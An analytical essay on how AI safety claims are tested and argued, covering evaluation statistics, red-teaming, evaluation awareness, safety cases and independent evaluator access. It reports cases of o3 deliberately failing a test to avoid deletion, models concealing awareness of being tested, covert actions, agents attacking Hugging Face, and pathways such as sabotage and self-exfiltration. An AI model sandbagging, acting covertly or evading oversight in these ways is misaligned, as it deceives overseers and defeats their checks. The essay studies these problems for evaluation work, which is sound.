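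The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the test requests resemble those the model will get in use, and that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Safety tests often break all of these assumptions. If the 3,000 requests consist of 100 requests, each worded 30 ways, and the model treats every wording of a request alike, the test has only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, or up to 300,000 failures a day.

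Repeated testing causes a similar problem. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the test of 3,000 requests. If its developer revises it after every failed test without changing the failure rate, there is a 64% chance that a version will pass within 20 rounds. The remedy is a final test on new requests, as with a benchmark score picked from many.

### Users who want the model to fail

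Batalis argues that a safety result, like a result from a drug test, applies only to the conditions of the test. A drug that slows the growth of two kinds of lung cancer cells in a dish may have no effect on other lung cancers, or may fail in a patient because it never reaches the tumor. For a chatbot, an important difference between test and use is that some users will try to make it fail.

If a model's true failure rate on some harmful request is 0.1%, an attacker who tries 3,000 wordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. This assumes that the attacker guesses blindly, but real attackers learn from refusals and tell each other what works. A low average failure rate is therefore weak evidence about what a determined person can get out of a model.

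Developers respond with red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model's safeguards as a hostile user would. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as the program's hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company may in future have to stop people more sophisticated than its existing methods can simulate, including teams working for governments. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, after comparing an automated system with the attacks outsiders made on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September.

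A failed attack by skilled testers is better evidence of safety than a pass on a fixed list of tests, because attackers look for weak points. But there is no accepted way to turn a failed attack into a bound like the one from the rule of three, since nobody knows how the testers' skill compares with that of later attackers. Failed attempts by people who answer a public offer of rewards may reveal little about what a government's specialists could do.

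### Getting the model to do its best

A test can miss a dangerous ability because the testers did not do enough to bring it out. Trying to bring out an ability through prompts, tools or further training is called elicitation, and it can change a result greatly. On the GSM8K word problems, one model's score quadrupled when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to write out its steps. A developer whose model does badly on a mathematics benchmark has a strong incentive to try harder. There is little such incentive in a test for dangerous abilities, because the developer wants a low score.

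In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien distinguishes tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model can do, from tests of propensity, which measure what it tends to do. Confusing the two can make a reassuring result meaningless. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may score zero on a biology test even though it knows the answers, and anyone who gets past the refusals can obtain that knowledge.

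Testers who want to measure the ability itself can use a version of the model with weaker safeguards, or train the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. Both require the developer's cooperation. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) includes both in its proposed minimum access for outside evaluators, along with the model's unedited reasoning. Testers should also report how much effort they put into elicitation. If a model's score is still rising when they have to stop, the result is only a lower limit on its ability.

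A model can also deliberately underperform without being told to, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien reports that the model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. This shows that a model can score low on a test it is able to pass, even when the testers' prompts and tools are good. It doesn't show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests, because the researchers had planted a strong motive.

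### When a model recognizes the test

Sandbagging is possible only if a model knows or suspects that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness has become common in leading models. O'Brien cites measurements by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor.

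In the worst case, a model never misbehaves in tests it recognizes, so those tests are not evidence of how it behaves in real use. Suppose such a model recognizes 80% of tests and completes 3,000 trials without a failure. Only the 600 trials it mistook for real use are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 50,000 failures a day at 10 million uses a day. If it recognizes every test, the trials provide no upper bound.

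A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens the evidence only if it changes the model's behavior, so researchers have tried to measure its effect. In the joint project, they edited o3's written reasoning before it acted. When they removed passages in which the model speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages elsewhere, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning may affect its behavior in other ways, but because adding and removing the idea of a test had opposite effects, that idea is the most likely cause. An ordinary test would therefore have considerably understated how often o3 acted covertly when it did not suspect a test.

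A model's reasoning reveals only some of its awareness that it is being tested. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found Mythos Preview put this awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%, while awareness visible only in its internal activity appeared at a rate of 6.5%. In later work, a method that translates internal activity into sentences showed signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in tests of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehavior increased. Suppressing these patterns is probably the most direct way to estimate how a model would act if it thought a situation was real, although the altered model may not behave quite as it normally does.

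Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume awareness is always present and affects every result they get from outside the model. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but the o3 experiment supports its concern. The assumption seems a little strong as a universal rule, because the effect presumably varies between models and tests, and some of it can be measured.

Developers do not always publish measurements of how evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness on 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal activity connected its suspicion of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic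 gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behavior. The complaint is fair, because the 43% would include transcripts where the model checks its arithmetic more carefully because it suspects a test, as well as transcripts where it decides not to steal a password for the same reason.

A skeptical reader of any safety report can ask whether a deceptive model would have produced the same results. Passing is evidence of honesty only to the extent that an honest model is more likely to pass than a deceptive one, which the likelihood ratio measures. Suppose a reader gives a 5% chance that a model is hiding harmful aims, and an honest model would pass the tests with probability 0.95. If a deceptive model would pass just as often, the reader's estimate should stay at 5% after a pass. If it would fail four times in ten, a pass lowers the estimate to about 3%.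 Adding more tests of the same kind does not help much if a model that can recognize one as a test can recognize them all.

Testers can also look for other evidence that a model is not deceiving them. They can examine earlier versions of the model, since a model that learned to deceive during training would probably have been clumsy at it for a while. They can train other models to deceive and count how many their tests catch, which gives a rough estimate of the number missing from the likelihood ratio, the chance that a deceptive model passes. Or they can look for evidence that the model cannot yet keep up a deception.

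Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely. It bases this on tests combined with experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, and the way the new models were trained. The limitations it lists include that evaluation awareness may be more common, and models may be better at acting covertly, than Anthropic believes.

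### Testing what developers have written

Even a sound test supports a developer's claim only if it tests that claim. Developers publish system cards with most major releases, and these documents usually contain many statements about safety. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante et al., 2026) examines how many such statements outsiders could test in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It covers statements about mental health and self-harm, violent and other harmful content, and bias.

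| | Claims |
|---|---|
| Safety claims identified | 56 |
| Testable by sending prompts to the model | 29 |
| Covered by at least one prompt from an existing benchmark | 17 |
| Covered, and open to refutation by a harmful answer | 9 |
| Contradicted by a confirmed counterexample | 6 |

Of the 27 claims that prompts could not test, 18 were about a model's internal behavior or about evaluations that an outsider cannot repeat. Six were about one component in isolation, and no prompt could objectively settle the other three. These claims may well be true, but readers have to take the developer's word for them. The figure of 17 comes from a single benchmark, SORRY-Bench, from which Moshood and colleagues chose 97 relevant requests. Other benchmarks might cover more of the claims.

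A harmful answer does not contradict every safety claim. One statement in the system cards was that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a model that does this is behaving as described. Moshood and colleagues therefore judged separately which claims a harmful answer would contradict.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests, so the benchmark score alone gave little cause for concern. The researchers then sent each model 1,836 altered versions. Automatic judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but seemed to comply with an altered version. Three researchers reviewed these cases and confirmed only 19. In many of the others, the altered request no longer had the original harmful purpose, or the model's answer did not really provide what was requested.

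The judges raised unconfirmed alarms in almost 300 of about 3,400 cases, or less than 9%. But confirmed failures were so rare that 94% of all alarms were unconfirmed. Reporting the raw number of alarms would have overstated the confirmed failures about sixteenfold. The count of 19 confirmed failures could also be too low, because people reviewed only the cases that the judges had flagged.

The 19 confirmed failures came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and original request that the researchers could compare. Such failures are uncommon, but they contradicted six of the nine claims because a single counterexample can refute a claim that a model does not do something. For the other three claims, Moshood and colleagues report only that they observed no counterexample, which is the right wording when tests find no failures.

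The count of six contradicted claims out of nine may still be somewhat harsh. In discussing a question-answering benchmark for bias, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to answer questions it could have answered, but that this did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. The counterexample was a list of slurs that the model wrote in response to a quite different request. If the claim is read as a statement about that benchmark, the list does not refute it. The three researchers agreed only moderately about which claims a harmful answer could contradict (0.457, where 1 is perfect agreement). Developers could prevent much of this disagreement by stating the conditions under which each claim is supposed to hold.

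### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. It acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Those scores help the company decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and what to work on next.

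The guidance defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. The tester gives the model an input and checks whether it did the right thing. These evaluations cover users who ask for something harmful and users who mean no harm but could be harmed by a bad answer, such as someone asking about the right dose of a drug. Refusing is often the wrong response to the second kind of user.

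Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a checklist the company wrote for a $5 million grant program, gives more specific advice, most of which would apply to other safety tests. It recommends that researchers define what counts as a pass and include cases of different severity. It also recommends scoring both harmful answers and needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Conversations should be realistic, often with several turns in which the risk grows, and researchers should test the product that the claim is about. A result from a developer's programming interface is poor evidence about a consumer chatbot, which may have different instructions and filters.

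The checklist recommends running each item several times and grading the results with a different language model from those being tested. Researchers should compare the model's grades with those of human experts and read a sample of the transcripts. They should also publish how well the grader and the experts agreed, acknowledge how simulated users differ from real ones, and release enough material for others to repeat the work.

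Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 different items for simple tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. If a model has no failures on samples of these sizes, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.3% and 3%, respectively. Such samples can reveal common problems and large differences between models, but they are much too small to show that a rare and severe failure will not occur in a product with millions of users.

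The advice is good and largely matches what outside critics of benchmarks have asked for. But a company can give sound advice on reporting and still leave out a number that readers need, as cheema's complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card illustrates.

### Can a system with no stated use pass a safety test?

Some critics think better tests would not solve the main problem. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) argue that engineers first decide what a system is for and under what conditions it should work, then test whether it does. In their view, a developer who sets out to build a system that can do anything has skipped the first step, and nobody can test the system properly for safety because nobody can list its normal operating conditions. They recommend building systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose instead.

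David Manheim makes a similar argument in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023), using the example of a metal rod. A manufacturer rates the rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range. A tester can then load it and see whether it bends too far, and the same rod may pass for one use and fail for another. Language models have no such specification. Red-teaming checks many known ways to fail, but Manheim considers it meaningless to say that a model has passed when no standard defines failure.

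Readers of Manheim's essay objected that safety does not depend on having a written standard. They argued that a rod that meets a standard would hold up a car just as well if the standard had never been written, and that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe without a standard for bears. Another reader pointed out that testers had tried and failed to get dangerous behavior out of GPT-4, which is at least some evidence that such behavior is hard to get. Manheim conceded part of this and argued more narrowly that if people cannot say in what specific way a system might be unsafe, they cannot claim that it is safe in that way. This narrower claim is hard to dispute, and it leaves room for testing general systems as long as the testers say what they are looking for.

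In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) proposed a remedy borrowed from automated driving, the operational design domain. Car manufacturers use it to specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a vehicle is meant to work. Similarly, a hospital might specify that it will use a language model only to summarize discharge notes written in English, and that a nurse will check each summary. Testers can then define failures clearly, such as leaving out a medication. They can also draw a random sample of real notes, so the rule of three applies much better than it does to a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything.

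The result holds only inside the domain. If doctors start asking the same model for diagnoses, the evidence no longer covers that use. Khlaaf's approach therefore suits organizations that deploy a model for a particular job better than it suits the developer, who sells one model for thousands of jobs.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators cannot test AI the way they crash-test cars. A crash test is useful because engineers have a causal theory that connects it to other crashes. For example, a car that protects its passengers at one speed should also protect them at lower speeds. According to the paper, no comparable theory links a deep learning model's test results to its behavior on other inputs, so benchmarks cannot give regulators the same kind of guarantee. *Beyond Benchmarks* proposes requiring human oversight for high-risk uses and clear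 risk warnings for the others.

Language models do break the pattern that makes crash tests informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved river-crossing puzzles with 100 pairs but had trouble with some smaller ones. Still, this is a stronger argument against extrapolating from tests than against testing in general. Testing a model on a random sample of real requests can put a bound on its failure rate without any theory of how it works, as long as the model and the mix of requests stay the same. Drawing conclusions about new kinds of request, or about people trying to cause harm, requires a causal theory.

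The best argument that tests can support safety claims about general systems is that testers can start from a hazard instead of a use. If a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, however skillfully they ask, no use of the model will lead to that harm, and testers don't need to list its uses. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* describes contextual tests, which measure how access to a model affects real-world outcomes, such as how much harm a hostile user could do with it. O'Brien mentions uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools. Uplift studies provide strong evidence, but they take a long time and need human participants, so they are hard to complete before a release.

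Testing for named hazards cannot cover a hazard that nobody has thought of, and it depends on good elicitation. It also works best while models lack the dangerous ability. Once a model has that ability, a developer has to show that the model will not use it and that safeguards will stop people who try to. Adversarial users and evaluation awareness then matter much more.

### Who has to prove what?

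When tests leave a question open, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof, so assigning that burden for a dangerous product is a decision about risk. Manheim complains that outside the field of AI safety, people who call a model safe often mean only "I haven't been convinced that it's going to fail and hurt anyone". By that definition, a model can count as safe because it has barely been tested.

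A precaution can be worth taking before there is proof of danger. If taking it means losing C but would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is greater than C ÷ L. If L is 1,000 times C, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough. That is far too low for a criminal conviction, but people buy insurance against fires that are less likely. The same calculation can favor releasing a model, because C includes whatever people lose while they wait. For example, withholding a model that finds security flaws also keeps it from people who would repair them.

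There is a good case for putting most of the burden of proof on the developer. It can examine the model's internals and training data, decides when to release the model, and earns money from it, while many of the people at risk have no say. The main objection, which is correct, is that nobody can prove a negative. A regulator who demanded proof that a model will never cause harm would therefore ban all models, including ones that save lives.

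A fair division of the burden of proof would require critics to name a hazard and describe a plausible way for the model to cause it, but not to prove that it will happen. The developer should then show, with stated confidence, that the failure is rarer than some tolerable rate, and explain how it dealt with adversarial users, elicitation and evaluation awareness. The tolerable rate should depend on the severity of the harm, and choosing it is a political decision that test results cannot settle.

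For many hazards, no practical test before release can show that failures are rare enough. Showing that a product will fail at most once in ten million requests would take 30 million trials without a failure, each graded correctly. O'Brien therefore recommends stronger safeguards and monitoring after release, and cites a report from NIST, the American standards agency, which found broad agreement on the need for monitoring but few validated methods. A developer can also release a model to a small group first and monitor its use. The requests are then real, and the model is less likely to treat them as a test. But the monitoring has to be good. If it catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is twice as high for the same number of requests with no detected failure.

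A gradual release is a sensible way to gather evidence about harms small enough to learn from, such as bad tax advice. But if the concern is that a model will help someone start an epidemic, the first observed failure could be the disaster that the tests were supposed to prevent. For hazards like that, developers need convincing evidence before they give anyone outside access, even though clean test results are hardest to interpret in these cases.

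## How is a safety argument built, and who can check it?

No practical test can show by itself that a leading model is safe enough to use, so developers combine test results with facts about how they trained the model and what would stop it from causing harm. Engineers call the result a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

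A safety case starts with a top claim and breaks it into sub-claims that would together establish it, with evidence under each. Take the hospital where a language model summarizes discharge notes and a nurse checks each summary. (The figures are invented.)

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | At most one summary in 5,000 leaves the hospital with a medication missing |
| Sub-claim 1 | The model omits a medication in at most 0.1% of summaries |
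| Evidence | Testers found no omissions in a random sample of 3,000 notes |
| Sub-claim 2 | Nurses catch at least 80% of omissions |
| Evidence | Nurses caught 180 of 200 omissions that testers had planted |

If both sub-claims hold, at most 0.1% × 20% of summaries, or one in 5,000, will have an omission that nobody catches. But the omissions the testers planted may have been easier to notice than real ones. If nurses catch only half of the real omissions, the rate could be as high as one in 2,000, and the top claim fails.

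Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. Some defeaters contradict a claim, as a batch of faulty summaries would. Others weaken the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false, as the doubt about planted omissions does. In a careful safety case, the writers list the defeaters they could think of and either answer each one or state that it remains open.

### Where safety cases come from and how they fail

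Safety cases are common in British industries where accidents are rare but disastrous, such as nuclear power and offshore oil. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, since detailed rules cannot anticipate every design. The same reasoning applies to language models, which change faster than anyone can write rules for them.

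The weakness of this approach is that the people who want to run the system also write the argument that it is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan despite having a recent safety case, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had been flying for more than 30 years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, since people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

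A safety case can also be right about every hazard it lists but omit the most important one. It can fail too if one of its sub-claims is false. If a top claim needs five sub-claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Each necessary step adds another way for the argument to fail, even if a longer argument looks more thorough. Extra evidence for a single step strengthens the argument, provided that the pieces of evidence would not all be wrong for the same reason.

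### Anthropic's case about misalignment

The most detailed public example for language models is Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on July 15. Its three parts are about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2, and its top claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic had called this risk "very low" in February.

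Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model with powerful access inside an organization could lead to catastrophe. The model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It could hide flaws in code or corrupt the training data of later models. It could copy itself to outside computers or run unsupervised on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine a government's decisions or another AI company.

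The argument then divides misalignment by whether Anthropic already knows about it. It further divides unknown misalignment into a pervasive kind, which affects a model's behavior nearly everywhere, and a context-dependent kind, which appears only in some situations. Anthropic makes eight numbered claims:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A judgment about how well models can undermine oversight without anyone noticing |
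| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misbehavior, which is worrying but falls well short of catastrophe |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Four lines of evidence from earlier models, experiments, training and tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar but weaker evidence, and the many steps a model would have to get right |
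| 5. If known or context-dependent misalignment led toward catastrophe, someone would likely prevent it | A model would probably need several attempts, and people would probably notice one of them |
| 6. The same is "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment | Limited, and Anthropic does not claim much confidence |
| 7. The eight pathways are sufficient | Anthropic's search for others |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The difficulty of planting it undetected, and a lack of people with a motive |

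Claim 7 guards against overlooking hazards, and it is hard to support with anything better than a record of having looked for them. Claim 3 is better supported because it rests on more than one line of evidence. For example, Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned and found the resulting behavior easy to detect. But it became less confident in this line of evidence after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being trained to. The change is to Anthropic's credit, because writers with a strong confirmation bias would have found a reason to treat the attack as irrelevant.

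Much of the argument depends on Claim 1. Anthropic has seen no severe sabotage, and this is good evidence that little has occurred only if its models are bad at hiding it. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three things: training gives a model a harmful aim, the tests miss it, and nobody stops what the model then does. If each has an independent probability of 10%, the chance of all three is 0.1%. (These figures are invented too.) Now suppose there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is wrong. A model with strong covert capabilities might get past the tests 80% of the time and past everyone watching it 80% of the time. The overall risk becomes:

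0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4%

The risk is four times as high as before, and more than three quarters of it comes from the unlikely case in which Claim 1 is false. In an argument with this structure, better evidence for Claim 1 is worth much more than another test that assumes Claim 1 is true.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument. The model may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, which would weaken Claim 1 and much of what follows from it. It may also be more aware of being evaluated, which would make the alignment tests less informative. Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, so experience with earlier models would be a poor guide. Finally, some kinds of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which would weaken Claim 4. The report also includes a review of the argument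 by Claude, which may have caught some mistakes but is weak as independent evidence, since the argument is about whether models like Claude are trustworthy.

The same report includes another weak link that was not listed. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats, 133 million in all, until April 2026. During those eleven months, a safety case could have cited excellent test results for the filters without readers learning that some traffic bypassed them. A safety case therefore also needs evidence that the safeguard is running on the traffic it is meant to cover.

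Anthropic disclosed this failure itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming things it had no duty to reveal, and considers the report mildly good news "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version cannot check that presumption, and the usual solution is to let an outsider read the private version.

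### What METR found when it checked

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times. One review covered the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before automating it completely.

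METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. A safety case can be a bad argument for a true claim. The bad argument still matters, because a company that gets away with using it for a harmless model may use it again for a more dangerous one.

The review of the August report was more serious. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration of its research is double the rate of progress before AI assistance. The public version of the report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but placed it below that threshold, "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than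 too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

"Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it understated the acceleration by omitting how close that estimate was to the threshold. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 1.3 and 3. The chance that it exceeds 2 is then about 47%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that figure somewhat, but readers of the public report had no reason to think the question was open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from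 the July models was low and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR also made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

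The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. On the public evidence alone, a skeptic could still argue that the speed-up was modest.

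According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions freely. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

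The redactions are a bigger problem because the hidden evidence required a lot of interpretation. If it were a single clear measurement, readers would only have to trust METR to copy it correctly. Instead, they also have to trust METR's judgment, because other experts who might interpret the evidence differently cannot see it.

### Why companies keep evidence secret

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had given similar reasons in its first risk report, a pilot covering the summer of 2025, where it withheld text that would help people misuse models and text whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. METR and an internal review team saw the full text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

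The misuse argument for redaction is strong for some material. A safety case about biological weapons may describe which questions get past the filters, and publishing that would defeat its purpose. The argument about acceleration is harder to assess. If METR is right that AI is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how Anthropic uses it could help competitors go faster too, which many people concerned about safety would not want. But redacting that account also protects Anthropic's lead, so in a borderline case an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic redacted for safety or for competitive advantage.

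Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluation as the way to narrow the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what outsiders know. Evaluators see the sensitive material and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. This can work only if they see enough of the material, are free to report what they find, and do not depend on the company for their income. Evaluators' contracts differ greatly on all three conditions.

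### What the evaluators have agreed to

METR's arrangements with Anthropic show how much the terms of an outside review can vary, even between the same two organizations within a few months. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR (2026) worked mainly from what Anthropic gave it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days in which it could test the model. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit.

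*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the misalignment part of the August report and relies only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

On October 15 Anthropic announced much broader access for a team of six from METR, a third-party evaluator. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes this access as close to what Anthropic's own risk team has, with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto the team's risk analyses, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

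On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman had also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redaction of confidential information; conditions on what employees say |
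| METR at OpenAI | First phase limited to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redaction of confidential information; possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal activity | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

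The restriction on internal-only models is probably the most damaging for a safety case. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one such model but can publish results only about released ones, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Developers use their most capable models internally first, and much of the misalignment risk would arise during that use. If METR had worked under the same rule at Anthropic, it could not have published a finding about Model 2. The safety oversight committee of OpenAI's parent foundation will receive Transluce's full findings, so someone outside management will at least read them.

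Apollo Research cannot publish anything that rests on what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is partly reasonable, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But employees are also the people most likely to know about undocumented weaknesses. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

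Companies may also ask for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. The principles OpenAI published in September include this, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers work in a similar way, since announcing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The drawback is that a review may describe models no longer in use. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 97 and 113 days after the date the report covers, and Anthropic had released newer models by then.

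The financial terms are stricter than many critics might expect. METR took no payment for its study of research acceleration, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers computing costs, lends equipment and workspace, and must approve the staff. Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz cites a report that it turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for over $5 billion, and thinks its role looks much like contract work. An interpretability company that helps OpenAI debug its training may well make models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check.

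### A dispute over access

Apollo's pilot is meant to examine four claims that closely resemble the sub-claims of a safety case: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Within three weeks, the pilot's scope was in dispute. On December 4, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

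Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the agreement. OpenAI's announcement promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models" and records of monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with one part of one model's training. But the announcement described only the first stage, and "selected" lets OpenAI choose which models to share. If Meinke is right, Apollo could at best partly check the first of the four claims and could say very little about internal use.

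One term of the contract did help in the dispute. Apollo had negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, Apollo might have had to choose between publishing a thin report and withdrawing without saying why.

### How much is the access worth?

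Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title. Access inside a company gives an evaluator the opportunity to collect evidence, but readers learn something only when the evaluator reports what it examined and what it found. A related objection is that only the company could repeat the work. Another laboratory can test a published claim about a released model, but METR's estimate for Anthropic includes unreleased models and private data, so only people at METR or Anthropic could show that the estimate is wrong.

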